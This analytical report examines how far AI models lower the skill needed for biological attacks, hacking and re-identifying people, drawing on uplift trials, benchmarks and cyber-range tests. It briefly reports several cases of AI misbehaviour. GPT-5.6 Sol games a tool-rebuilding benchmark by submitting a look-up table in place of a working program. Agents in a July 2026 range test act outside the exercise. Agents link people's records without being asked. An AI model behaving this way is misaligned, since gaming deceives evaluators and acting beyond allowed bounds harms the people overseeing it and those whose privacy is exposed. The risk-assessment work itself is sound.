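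Odds of success that are 4.7 times as high make success almost five times as likely only when it is rare. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would imply 34% with AI, a little over three times as many. If 50% had succeeded, it would imply 82%, less than twice as many. The Institute's report gives the ratio without the two success rates, so an assessor cannot use it directly in a risk estimate. Still, even the low end of the interval is a substantial effect.

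The Institute scores protocols that models write themselves on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024, and the Institute had some of them checked in a real laboratory. This is good evidence that the instructions can work, although the Institute notes that non-experts generally find protocols hard to follow as well as to write.

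AI models might help novices troubleshoot experiments. On the Institute's questions about what went wrong in a biology experiment, experts scored 44% and the best models of 2025 scored almost 90% higher than that, or above 80%. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts on questions that included photographs and imitated the way a novice would ask for advice.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from the same period often gave beginners wrong advice in the Active Site trial, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. Troubleshooting scores probably overstate how much a model helps a beginner, because a prepared question contains the information needed to answer it, while a real beginner may leave out the step that failed.

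Deciding what to do next seems harder for models than explaining what happened. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records available at the time of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics laboratories and asked them to choose the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria, and the other three met between 18% and 30%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment.

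The grading rewards agreement with the laboratory's decision, though another choice might sometimes have been just as good. Single-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the knowledge they needed, but they lacked the judgement to see which part of it mattered. Jia and colleagues estimate that people take years to acquire this kind of expertise.

### Whether help to experts matters more

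Most trials have tested beginners. Anthropic ran such trials before releasing Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. This finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The paper also criticises earlier uplift trials for being small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants.

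Some biosecurity specialists think people who already have training pose the greater danger. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black recall that the field first expected chatbots to "raise the floor" by making knowledge accessible to novices, and specialised biological models to "raise the ceiling" of what experts could do. An expert can already do the hands-on work that stopped most of Active Site's beginners, so may need only good advice, and might also be able to cause much greater harm. The hints in LabBench support this argument, since an expert is far more likely than a beginner to know which hint to add.

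The reply is that novices far outnumber experts. In the earlier example, AI's help to novices added 9 successful attacks a year. If AI also raised the success rate of the 10 expert attempts from 20% to 30%, that would add only one. Help to experts would then matter more only if an expert's attack did more than nine times as much harm as a novice's. That is quite possible with biological weapons, where one outbreak can be thousands of times as deadly as another. If novices made 100 attempts instead of 1,000, AI would add 0.9 successful novice attacks a year, about as many as it added for experts, before counting any difference in harm.

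So the dispute depends mainly on how many novices would try and how much more harmful an expert's attack would be, which desk tests don't measure. The tests suggest that novices gain more on written questions. On the pathogen test, copying the average model's answers would raise a beginner's score from 10% to 41% and an expert's from 31% to 41%. But the study had no group of experts using AI, so it could not show whether experts with a model would score higher than the model alone.

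OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which documents the model's abilities and risks, describes how two leading pandemic scientists used a version without guardrails to look for ideas for new biological threats. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative or novel ways. This is mildly reassuring, but the scientists used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge, so the exercise is weak evidence of what experts could achieve by using their own knowledge to direct the model.

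AI assistance to experts raises the risk, but it doesn't change the assumption that few people have the skill to carry out an attack. If AI also gives novices that skill, the assumption becomes false, and an assessment that counts only trained attackers needs a larger correction than if AI helped only experts. This is true even if experts remain the greater danger.

### Rebuilding tools that developers withhold

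The division between floor and ceiling also no longer holds if an AI agent can build the specialist's tools for a person without the training. Some developers of AI programs that design molecules or proteins describe their methods in a paper but withhold the software, partly to prevent misuse. This safeguard works only as long as few people can rebuild the software from the description.

In *ReproBAIT*, published in October 2026, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues tested that premise for the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio by asking coding agents, which write and run software, to rebuild selected functions of three tools. The agents had 12 hours per attempt, one graphics processor and no internet access. They received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the original paper. The table lists the tools from simplest to most complex and gives the agents' scores as a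 percentage of the original tool's score on one main measure.

| Tool | Score compared with the original | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A molecule-design tool whose code is secret | 99% to 102% (averages for the four models) | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 53% to 112.5% (all attempts) | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

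An agent could score above 100% without improving on the original tool, because the agents were optimizing a single metric, which the original developers had less reason to do. For the secret tool, the metric was the share of its molecules that are chemically valid, and a valid molecule may still be useless. Muthupandiyan and colleagues claim only that agents can reproduce selected functions.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score appeared to match that of the hardest tool, but the model had submitted a look-up table of known protein structures instead of a working design program. The other models scored between zero and 60%, and even the best of them produced an unnaturally narrow range of structures. These results don't establish that such tools are beyond current agents, because the time limit may have been the main obstacle. The original developers' own training code scored zero when the researchers ran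 it for the same 12 hours.

Withholding details made little difference. For ProteinMPNN, agents scored an average of 84.5% when they had only the abstract and 92.2% when they had the whole paper. The models may have remembered some of the missing details, since ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years. An automated check found clear or possible signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts on ProteinMPNN, compared with 3 of 24 on the secret tool.

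People still chose the tools, supplied the training data, provided a way to measure success, and paid for the computer. Gathering suitable data can be a large project, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues think that controlling access to data deserves more study as a way to limit misuse. The agents supplied the programming and machine-learning expertise, which used to be scarce. Rebuilding AlphaFold2, a much larger tool that predicts protein structures, had taken dozens of academics. The researchers could not test Claude Fable 5 because a guardrail led it to refuse the task.

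### Laboratories that AI agents run

AutoDNA, an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also carries out physical experiments. A user describes an experiment in ordinary language, AI agents plan it, and robotic arms move the samples between instruments. In one demonstration, the laboratory stored a digital message in DNA and recovered it exactly. That took 11,382 hardware operations, according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work* (2026). In another demonstration, its yields of synthesised DNA were comparable to those of experts.

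EconoTimes describes the human role as limited to maintenance, such as restocking supplies. Turner, drawing on the paper's methods section, reports that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, dealt with several equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Turner's account is more believable because it is more specific.

The experiments used only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals, so the AutoDNA paper does not show that a novice could use such a laboratory for dangerous work. Turner is more concerned about what happens as access widens. AutoDNA tests its instructions in a simulation before running them. The simulation can catch an attempt to measure a sample that is not yet in the machine, but it would not catch a well-planned experiment with a harmful purpose. Turner wants laboratories to screen for such experiments separately. Haibo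 Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, agrees that the system would need extra guardrails, including human authorisation and a way to pause an experiment.

People did similar jobs in an earlier system from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab* describes how GPT-5 designed successive rounds of experiments and cut the cost of making a protein by 40% compared with the best previous method. Staff prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials. Early on, repeated measurements of the same mixture sometimes differed by more than 40%, and staff adjusted the solutions by hand until the typical difference fell to 17%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*.

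In both laboratories, the people running the equipment supplied the know-how that the person requesting the experiment would otherwise have needed. This weakens risk assessments that rely on attackers lacking expertise, but the expertise is still necessary. An attacker would need a laboratory of this kind or access to somebody else's, where an operator could refuse the request.

### OpenAI's evaluations of November 2026

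OpenAI's newest tests examine smaller parts of laboratory work. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench on 6 November, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that older benchmarks used charts and images chosen for publication, whereas real laboratories produce failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but models still fall short in some areas. The agent sees only data that somebody else has collected, so the test does not cover physical laboratory work.

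According to Turner, the GPT-6.2 system card describes three further tests. In one, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. This test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the answers, but 21 results are too few for a precise score. In another, the model has to invent new methods for predicting biological data, and OpenAI grades accuracy and novelty separately. Scientists still pick the questions in both of these tests, and in the first they also run the experiments.

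The third test, by the company Sequitur Research, comes closest to showing whether a model could replace a trained biologist. In a simulated laboratory, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results. It had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further human guidance. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory.

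The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which few attackers would have. It also does not show how the model would handle problems that nobody thought to simulate, like the unreliable measurements at Ginkgo. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result, so an assessor would not know how far to change an estimate even after a high score.

SecureBio, an outside tester, judged GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change" (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). That comparison does not show how much more people can do with the model than they could before they had any AI models.

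## Hacking trials with people and tests of agents that exploit software flaws

Hacking does not require a laboratory or manual skill, so a novice with good advice does not face the obstacle that stopped most of Active Site's beginners. Yet in a trial with 157 participants, those who used 2025 chatbots gained little from them. A few months after the trial ended, an AI agent solved all of the trial's challenges with almost no human help.

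### What people gained from a chatbot

RAND ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cyber security. They attempted capture-the-flag challenges, which are legal hacking exercises completed by retrieving a hidden string from a practice system. About half could consult leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the rest had no AI.

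The challenges covered network operations, operating system weaknesses, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three attack chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most differences in completion were not statistically significant.

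A trial of this size cannot measure an 18-point gain precisely. Suppose each group had 40 novices, and 20% finished in the group without AI and 38% in the group with it. The 95% interval for the gain would run from about −1 to 37 points. The difference between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain would be even less certain. RAND treats that difference as a possible sign of skill-levelling, a pattern seen in other studies, in which AI helps less skilled people most. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve, if more of them could finish the easiest chain without AI.

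Like Active Site's workflow, the harder chains were too difficult to reveal much about uplift. The results do show that a 2025 chatbot was not enough for these participants to complete a difficult attack in eight hours.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither figure was statistically significant. If AI helped some slow workers finish who would otherwise have given up, they lowered the AI group's average speed, and the real gain was larger.

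Guardrails also hindered the participants who had AI. A model refused to answer half of them, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Active Site had removed the filters from its models, but RAND's participants used models with filters in place. RAND's trial may therefore understate how much the same models could help an attacker who did not face refusals.

### The same challenges with an agent

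Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) write in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that RAND then gave the same challenges to a publicly available AI agent. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the model use cost less than $20 in total.

| | People with 2025 chatbots | Agent in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | All solved |
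| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Who was in charge | Novices and technical participants | RAND's researchers |

The researchers' instructions to the agent showed no meaningful knowledge of hacking. Beyond that, they mostly stepped in when a process hung.

The re-test used newer models than the trial did, and they acted directly instead of advising a person. It cannot show how much each change contributed, but an assessor who wants to know what an attacker can do today doesn't need that breakdown. Anyone who read the trial's results in January and concluded that AI adds little to a novice's chances would have been badly wrong by the spring. Repeating a fixed set of challenges takes little effort and can reveal such a change.

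The re-test included no new novices, so the claim in its title is an inference, though a reasonable one because the person in charge contributed so little. But the researchers knew the challenges and could probably tell a stuck agent from a slow one, whereas a novice might stop a run that was about to succeed. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people would find installing and running the agent daunting, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can explain how to do it.

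Each practice system also contained a weakness for participants to find, and nobody was watching for intruders or trying to stop them. The result therefore applies mainly to neglected systems. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". An agent can now write, on demand, the kind of attack program that script kiddies had to copy from others.

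The researchers also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on a target. This is a minor problem for the test, because such a run is easier than a fresh one. It matters more for organisations that clean up only part of a breach, since the next attacker may need less skill than the first.

On tasks like these, an assessor using the Common Criteria table can no longer give a product much credit for the expertise an attack requires. The assessor can still give credit for the difficulty of gaining access, because the agent started with a connection to its targets and a real attacker may have to obtain one.

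### Weak teams solved more and strong teams worked faster

The re-test had almost no human involvement. Other studies looked at how people and agents work together, and whether less skilled or more skilled people gain more from it.

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held a 72-hour contest called NeuroGrid with 36 challenges. The company analysed the results of 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

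The contest reported in IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) showed the same skill-levelling as RAND's trial in solve rates, but not in speed. AI teams overall solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, but among the top 5% the ratio was only 1.7, with solve rates of 27% and 16%, so AI helped weaker teams more on this measure. The article's headline fits only the speed results. Lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops, while elite teams with AI worked about four times as fast as elite teams without it.

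The assumption that attackers lack expertise depends more on how many people can succeed than on how fast they do it. A novice who takes 12.5% longer but gets in still counts as a successful attacker. The speed of the best teams matters more to defenders, who may have planned their response around how long a human attack takes.

The contest is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the teams chose whether to use AI. Those who entered with an agent probably knew more about computers than a typical novice. More than half of the human-only teams solved no challenges, and some may have tried one and left, which would inflate the ratio of 3.2. If the company took the top 5% of each group, the comparison of elite teams includes only six that used AI. AI also had clear limits. There were three challenges that no AI team solved, and the best human-only team solved more challenges than the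 best AI team.

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, show why weaker participants may waste some of the help they get from AI. They studied 41 people in a 24-hour university contest with 17 newly written challenges. Twenty-two had little or no knowledge of such contests. All 41 had access to an AI assistant, and the researchers analysed 2,299 chat messages.

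As the contest went on, teams handed larger parts of the work to the assistant. Experts gave it detailed, relevant information, while novices tended to write vague requests and ask again when an answer failed. Tang and colleagues conclude that the participants' questions often limited the results more than the model's reasoning did. But people who knew little about hacking and a lot about using AI achieved competitive scores. Some beginners also used the assistant to learn what they lacked and solved challenges they could not have attempted without it.

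The researchers also ran agents on the same challenges without human partners. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and its model use cost $96.32. The agents took about a fifth of the human teams' total running time. They did not run into the flawed reasoning and refusals that participants had complained of. In the biology study, models also often scored higher alone than beginners did using them. A novice's inability to ask good questions matters less when the agent needs few of them.

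*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a case study that followed one computer science student for almost a year. The student, who was one of the paper's two authors, had never hacked anything before but had about six years of experience running computer systems. She compared her results on five challenges with those of 29 people who had tried the same ones. She found that an AI agent made it easier to start because it gave her an overview and a structure to follow. Her experience fits RAND's finding that novices gained most in the early stages, but it is weak evidence about someone who has never used a command line.

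### Known and unknown flaws

Real attackers often exploit published flaws. The software vendor has usually issued a patch, so the attack works only on systems whose operators have not installed it. An unknown flaw has no patch yet, so even a careful organisation may be exposed. Finding an unknown flaw used to take much more skill than exploiting a known one, because somebody else had already discovered the known flaw.

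In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested whether AI agents could exploit known flaws when given published descriptions of them. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) cites this as an early example. It also lists results that Anthropic reported in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access. Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems. It also produced 181 working exploits for Firefox's engine, although the test setup left out protections that an attacker would normally have to defeat.

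Exploiting a software flaw is still harder for many agents than finding one. *CyberBinGym* (November 2026) tested three agents on compiled software, the form companies ship, without the source code. The agents reproduced the known flaw in most tasks but built working exploits in only 20%, 6% and 0% of tasks. Reproducing a flaw may only crash a program, whereas these exploits had to retrieve a secret from the system under attack.

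Even a 20% success rate can give an attacker a good chance of getting in, because one successful attack is enough. If an organisation had left ten such flaws unrepaired, and an agent had an independent 20% chance of exploiting each, the chance that at least one attack would succeed would be 89%. That chance would be lower if the agent failed on several flaws for the same reason, or if the organisation installed repairs quickly and so left fewer flaws to try.

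Cost is also falling within reach of individuals. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reports results on a benchmark of 869 exploitation tasks:

| System | Exploits that hit the intended flaw | Average cost per task | Cost per successful exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger system built on an open-weight model | 157 (18%) | $20.91 | $116 |
| GPT-5.5 | 129 (15%) | $35.43 | $239 |
| Cheaper system built on an open-weight model | 79 (9%) | $4.80 | $53 |

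The last column shows total spending, including on failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. An attacker who cared only about success would choose the first system, but one with many possible targets and little money might do better with the third. Both systems run on models that their developers cannot withdraw. The costs cover computing but not the expertise used to design the systems, although a later user would not have to pay for that expertise again.

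### How quickly the agents have improved

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on hacking tasks since 2023. Late that year, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. By late 2025, the best models completed half of those tasks, and one had become the first to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires a person to have more than ten years of experience. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

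AISI also measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. The length is how long the task would take a human expert. A model with an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If time horizons double every *d* months, then after *t* months:

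H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated *d*, the doubling time for AI cyber capabilities, at eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Lyptus Research, a separate group, found a doubling time of 5.7 months using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

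| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both of AISI's trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the latest models' improvements are in line with long-term trends, and cites an accurate forecast of scores on a software engineering benchmark. The two positions are based partly on different tests. Even under the slowest estimate in the table, task length nearly triples within a year, so an assessor doesn't have to choose between them.

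These figures are approximate because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the upper limit of the model's abilities.

Results also depend on the budget, meaning how much text a model may process per task. AISI caps this budget, which keeps models comparable but understates what they can do. When Lyptus gave one model five times the budget, its time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. An attacker willing to pay for more processing can therefore get further with the same model.

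Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but it should not reassure risk assessors, because it is harder to keep two such models from attackers than one.

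### From single tasks to whole networks

Taking over a company's network requires an attacker to complete many steps in sequence, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. A later version of the model finished it in six of ten attempts and also solved Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system, in three of ten.

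If every step of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent of the others, a 30% chance of finishing would imply a 96.3% chance of passing each step, and a 60% chance of finishing would imply 98.4%. The later version could then have doubled its success rate by improving only about two percentage points per step.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these two ranges. Each doubling of the computing power a model used added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

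AISI had planted a route to success in these early ranges, so a model only had to find it. But in June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reported that leading systems had completed part of a realistic set of attack tasks and had also found flaws that were not in the benchmark. A harder test of this ability followed in November.

### A network with no planted way in

Zero Energy imitates the internal network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody deliberately left a way in, so a model had to find one.

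Two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It might not always succeed, but if its true success rate on this network were below about 78%, twelve successes in twelve runs would have less than a 5% chance. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This weakens the old reassurance that unskilled attackers can only repeat what experts have worked out.

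Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main things a real attacker would face that the test left out. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching and responding. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. A configuration mistake let the models reach more internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no passwords, but began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold.

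The result is therefore strong evidence about the models' ability to move through a well-built network, but weak evidence about their ability to get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version. It also thinks the models can probably do more than the range could show. The models had no internet access during the tests, which may have limited their performance.

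AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, according to the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets people who want fuller access for security work, so a novice using the public version does not get the model as it was when it solved Zero Energy.

How long that protection lasts depends partly on open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models tested in mid-2026 performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with the closed models in the comparison and between $1 and $46 with the open-weight models.

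If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, open-weight models would match it between March and June 2027. The later end of that range seems more likely because the gap was wider on whole networks than on single tasks. AISI warns that the gap may not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jumps of 2026.

The NCSC's response to Zero Energy, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, says that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

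### When somebody is defending

On a test range without active defenders, a clumsy attacker can keep trying until the budget runs out. AISI's early ranges did not penalise a model for setting off security alerts. On a live system, a noisy attempt may alert a defender who then closes the way in, so an attacker also needs the skill to avoid notice. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want tests with active defenders, though these are more expensive to build and their results depend on how good the defenders are. They also point out that testing only attacks leaves out any help AI gives defenders.

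Early results with defenders are mixed. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), AI agents attacked two simulated networks while another AI agent defended them. The attackers compromised the first, which resembled a company's network, in every experiment. On the second, the defender always held out or reached a stalemate. The researchers used a leading model for the attack and, in some experiments, a much smaller model for the defence.

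Such a consistent split suggests that the network itself can matter a great deal, even when the attacker is equally capable, but two networks are too few to show which differences between them decided the outcome. An organisation cannot assume that its own network resembles the second one. The result also does not show that a novice with a capable agent will get into any network.

AISI also tested models on a staging copy of its own cloud infrastructure, which is closer to a live system. The models found real configuration mistakes, which AISI used to improve its security. More advanced monitoring flagged repeated attempts to obtain access and unexpected traffic. The clearest results came from the methods that took the most human effort, either to engineer the test or to guide the agent. This favours skilled attackers over novices, although the exercise was short and had a different purpose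 from a break-in.

Practice exercises do not always stay separate from live systems either. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's range tests acted outside the exercise. That incident began with professional testers, so it is little evidence of what novices can do. Evidence about novices on live systems has to come from real breaches.

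## Automated re-identification and data extraction

Released datasets are often public or for sale, as is much of the information needed to match names to the records, so an attacker can try to re-identify people without breaking into any system.

Researchers have known for decades that people can be re-identified from anonymous data. In 2000 Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth could single out 87% of Americans. A few years later, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews. But as Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, such attacks took specialised expertise, algorithms written for the particular data and a lot of checking by hand. Hardly anyone would go to that trouble to identify an ordinary person. According to Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) in *AI Agents Enable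 Mass Profiling*, American law calls this protection practical obscurity.

### The Netflix attack without the specialists

Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix attack with AI agents. Each agent received a few of one person's film ratings, with some of the scores and dates altered, and had to find that person among 1,000 anonymous records. The agents had only general instructions in plain language, whereas the original attack used a hand-tuned formula that gave more weight to rare films.

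| Films known | Original method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

GPT-5 did at least as well as a method that two specialists had designed, which is good evidence that an agent can replace expertise. Claude's result with two films varied widely between samples. The test was easier than many real attacks because the right person was always among the 1,000.

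An agent may identify someone without being asked to. In another test, Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of small invented datasets with one person in common and asked for ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 46 of 60 cases, and GPT-5 did so in 8. Each dataset had only ten records, so there were few other people to confuse with the shared person.

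### From a phone's movements to a name

Thees and colleagues tested whether agents could identify people from the kind of location data that commercial brokers sell. Forty-three volunteers in Switzerland gave their home and work addresses and agreed to let the agents try to identify them. The researchers simulated three weeks of phone locations around those addresses, adding invented leisure stops and errors like those in a real broker's data. The agents could use only public sources, without fake profiles or other deception.

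An attempt counted as a full re-identification only if the agents named the right person. Finding the right household was a partial success. The researchers also searched the web by hand and judged that 25 of the 43 volunteers could be fully identified. The agents named 18 of those 25 (72%), or 41.9% of all 43 volunteers.

An organisation deciding whether to release data will seldom know which people are easy to find, so the lower figure is more useful to it. The 72% also depends on the researchers' own searches, and the true rate is lower if they missed people who could have been identified.

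The agents named 19 people, 18 of them correctly. Each attempt took 17 minutes on average and cost $2.24 in model use, or about $5.35 per correct identification when failed attempts are included. No human analyst tried the same task, so the study cannot show how much time or money the agents saved.

For comparison, Thees and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which John Krumm named about 5% of 172 drivers from GPS records, using simple software and an online phone directory. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because Krumm's drivers had real GPS records and his directory had many gaps. The Swiss results also depended partly on good public records. Nineteen of the volunteers appeared in a public residential register, and the agents identified such people more easily.

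### Interviews with the names taken out

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. The 125 scientists among them described recent research projects, often in detail. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 scientist interviews that mentioned published work and had an agent search for that work. The agent found it in six cases. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

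Finding a paper narrows the interviewee down to its authors. Some of the six had discussed a thesis, which identified them outright because a thesis has a single author. The model's confidence was equally high in a seventh case, but Li did not count it because the paper was probably still under review. That person may become identifiable when the paper is published.

The six identifications are 25% of the 24 interviews in which scientists discussed their publications, but less than 5% of all 125 interviews with scientists. Another team tried 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged that its agent had identified nine people correctly and two wrongly. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) then examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches that held up to checking, or 3.4%. The rate for scientists who discuss their publications is therefore a poor guide to the risk for everyone else. All these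 counts depend on the researchers' judgement, because nobody has published the interviewees' names.

Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public information about people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they knew who each interview was based on. The five best set-ups identified the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews, and two of the five used open-weight models. These people had shared a lot about themselves online, so the result is not an estimate for the general population.

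Wen and Li also tested how much removing names helps. They automatically masked the names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews that at least one set-up had solved. At least one set-up still succeeded on 85% of them. A job, a project and a period of time can together identify one person even when every name is removed.

### Online accounts and wrong names

Recall and precision both matter when an attacker tries to name the people behind many accounts. Recall is the share of identifiable people the attacker names correctly, and precision is the share of the attacker's answers that are right. An attacker who answers only when sure will have high precision and low recall.

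*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) reports a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent to identify each person. It identified 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, a recall of 67% at 90% precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

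In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts in a pool of about 89,000. Recall was 45.1% at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for an adapted version of the Netflix attack. Recall fell to 2.8% at the same precision when they tried to match users of one film forum with users of others from their opinions about films alone. It was higher for users who had mentioned more of the same films in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3% for users with only one film in common between their accounts and 48% for those with at least ten.

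In all these tests, every person had a match to find. In a real search many won't, and each of them is another chance to name somebody wrongly. Lermen and colleagues express precision as

precision = πR ÷ (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of people who have a match, R is the share of those whom the attacker matches correctly, and W is the share matched wrongly. F is the share of people without a match for whom the attacker gives one anyway. Suppose R is 50% and both W and F are 1%. If everyone has a match, precision is 98%. If only one person in a hundred does, it is 33%, although the method is exactly the same.

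Lermen and colleagues calculate that a cautious attacker could still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. Their test looks too small to support this estimate. They tested about 5,000 people without a match, so the calculation requires that none of them was falsely matched. But zero false matches among 5,000 people is compatible with an underlying rate as high as 0.06%, which would put precision below 2%.

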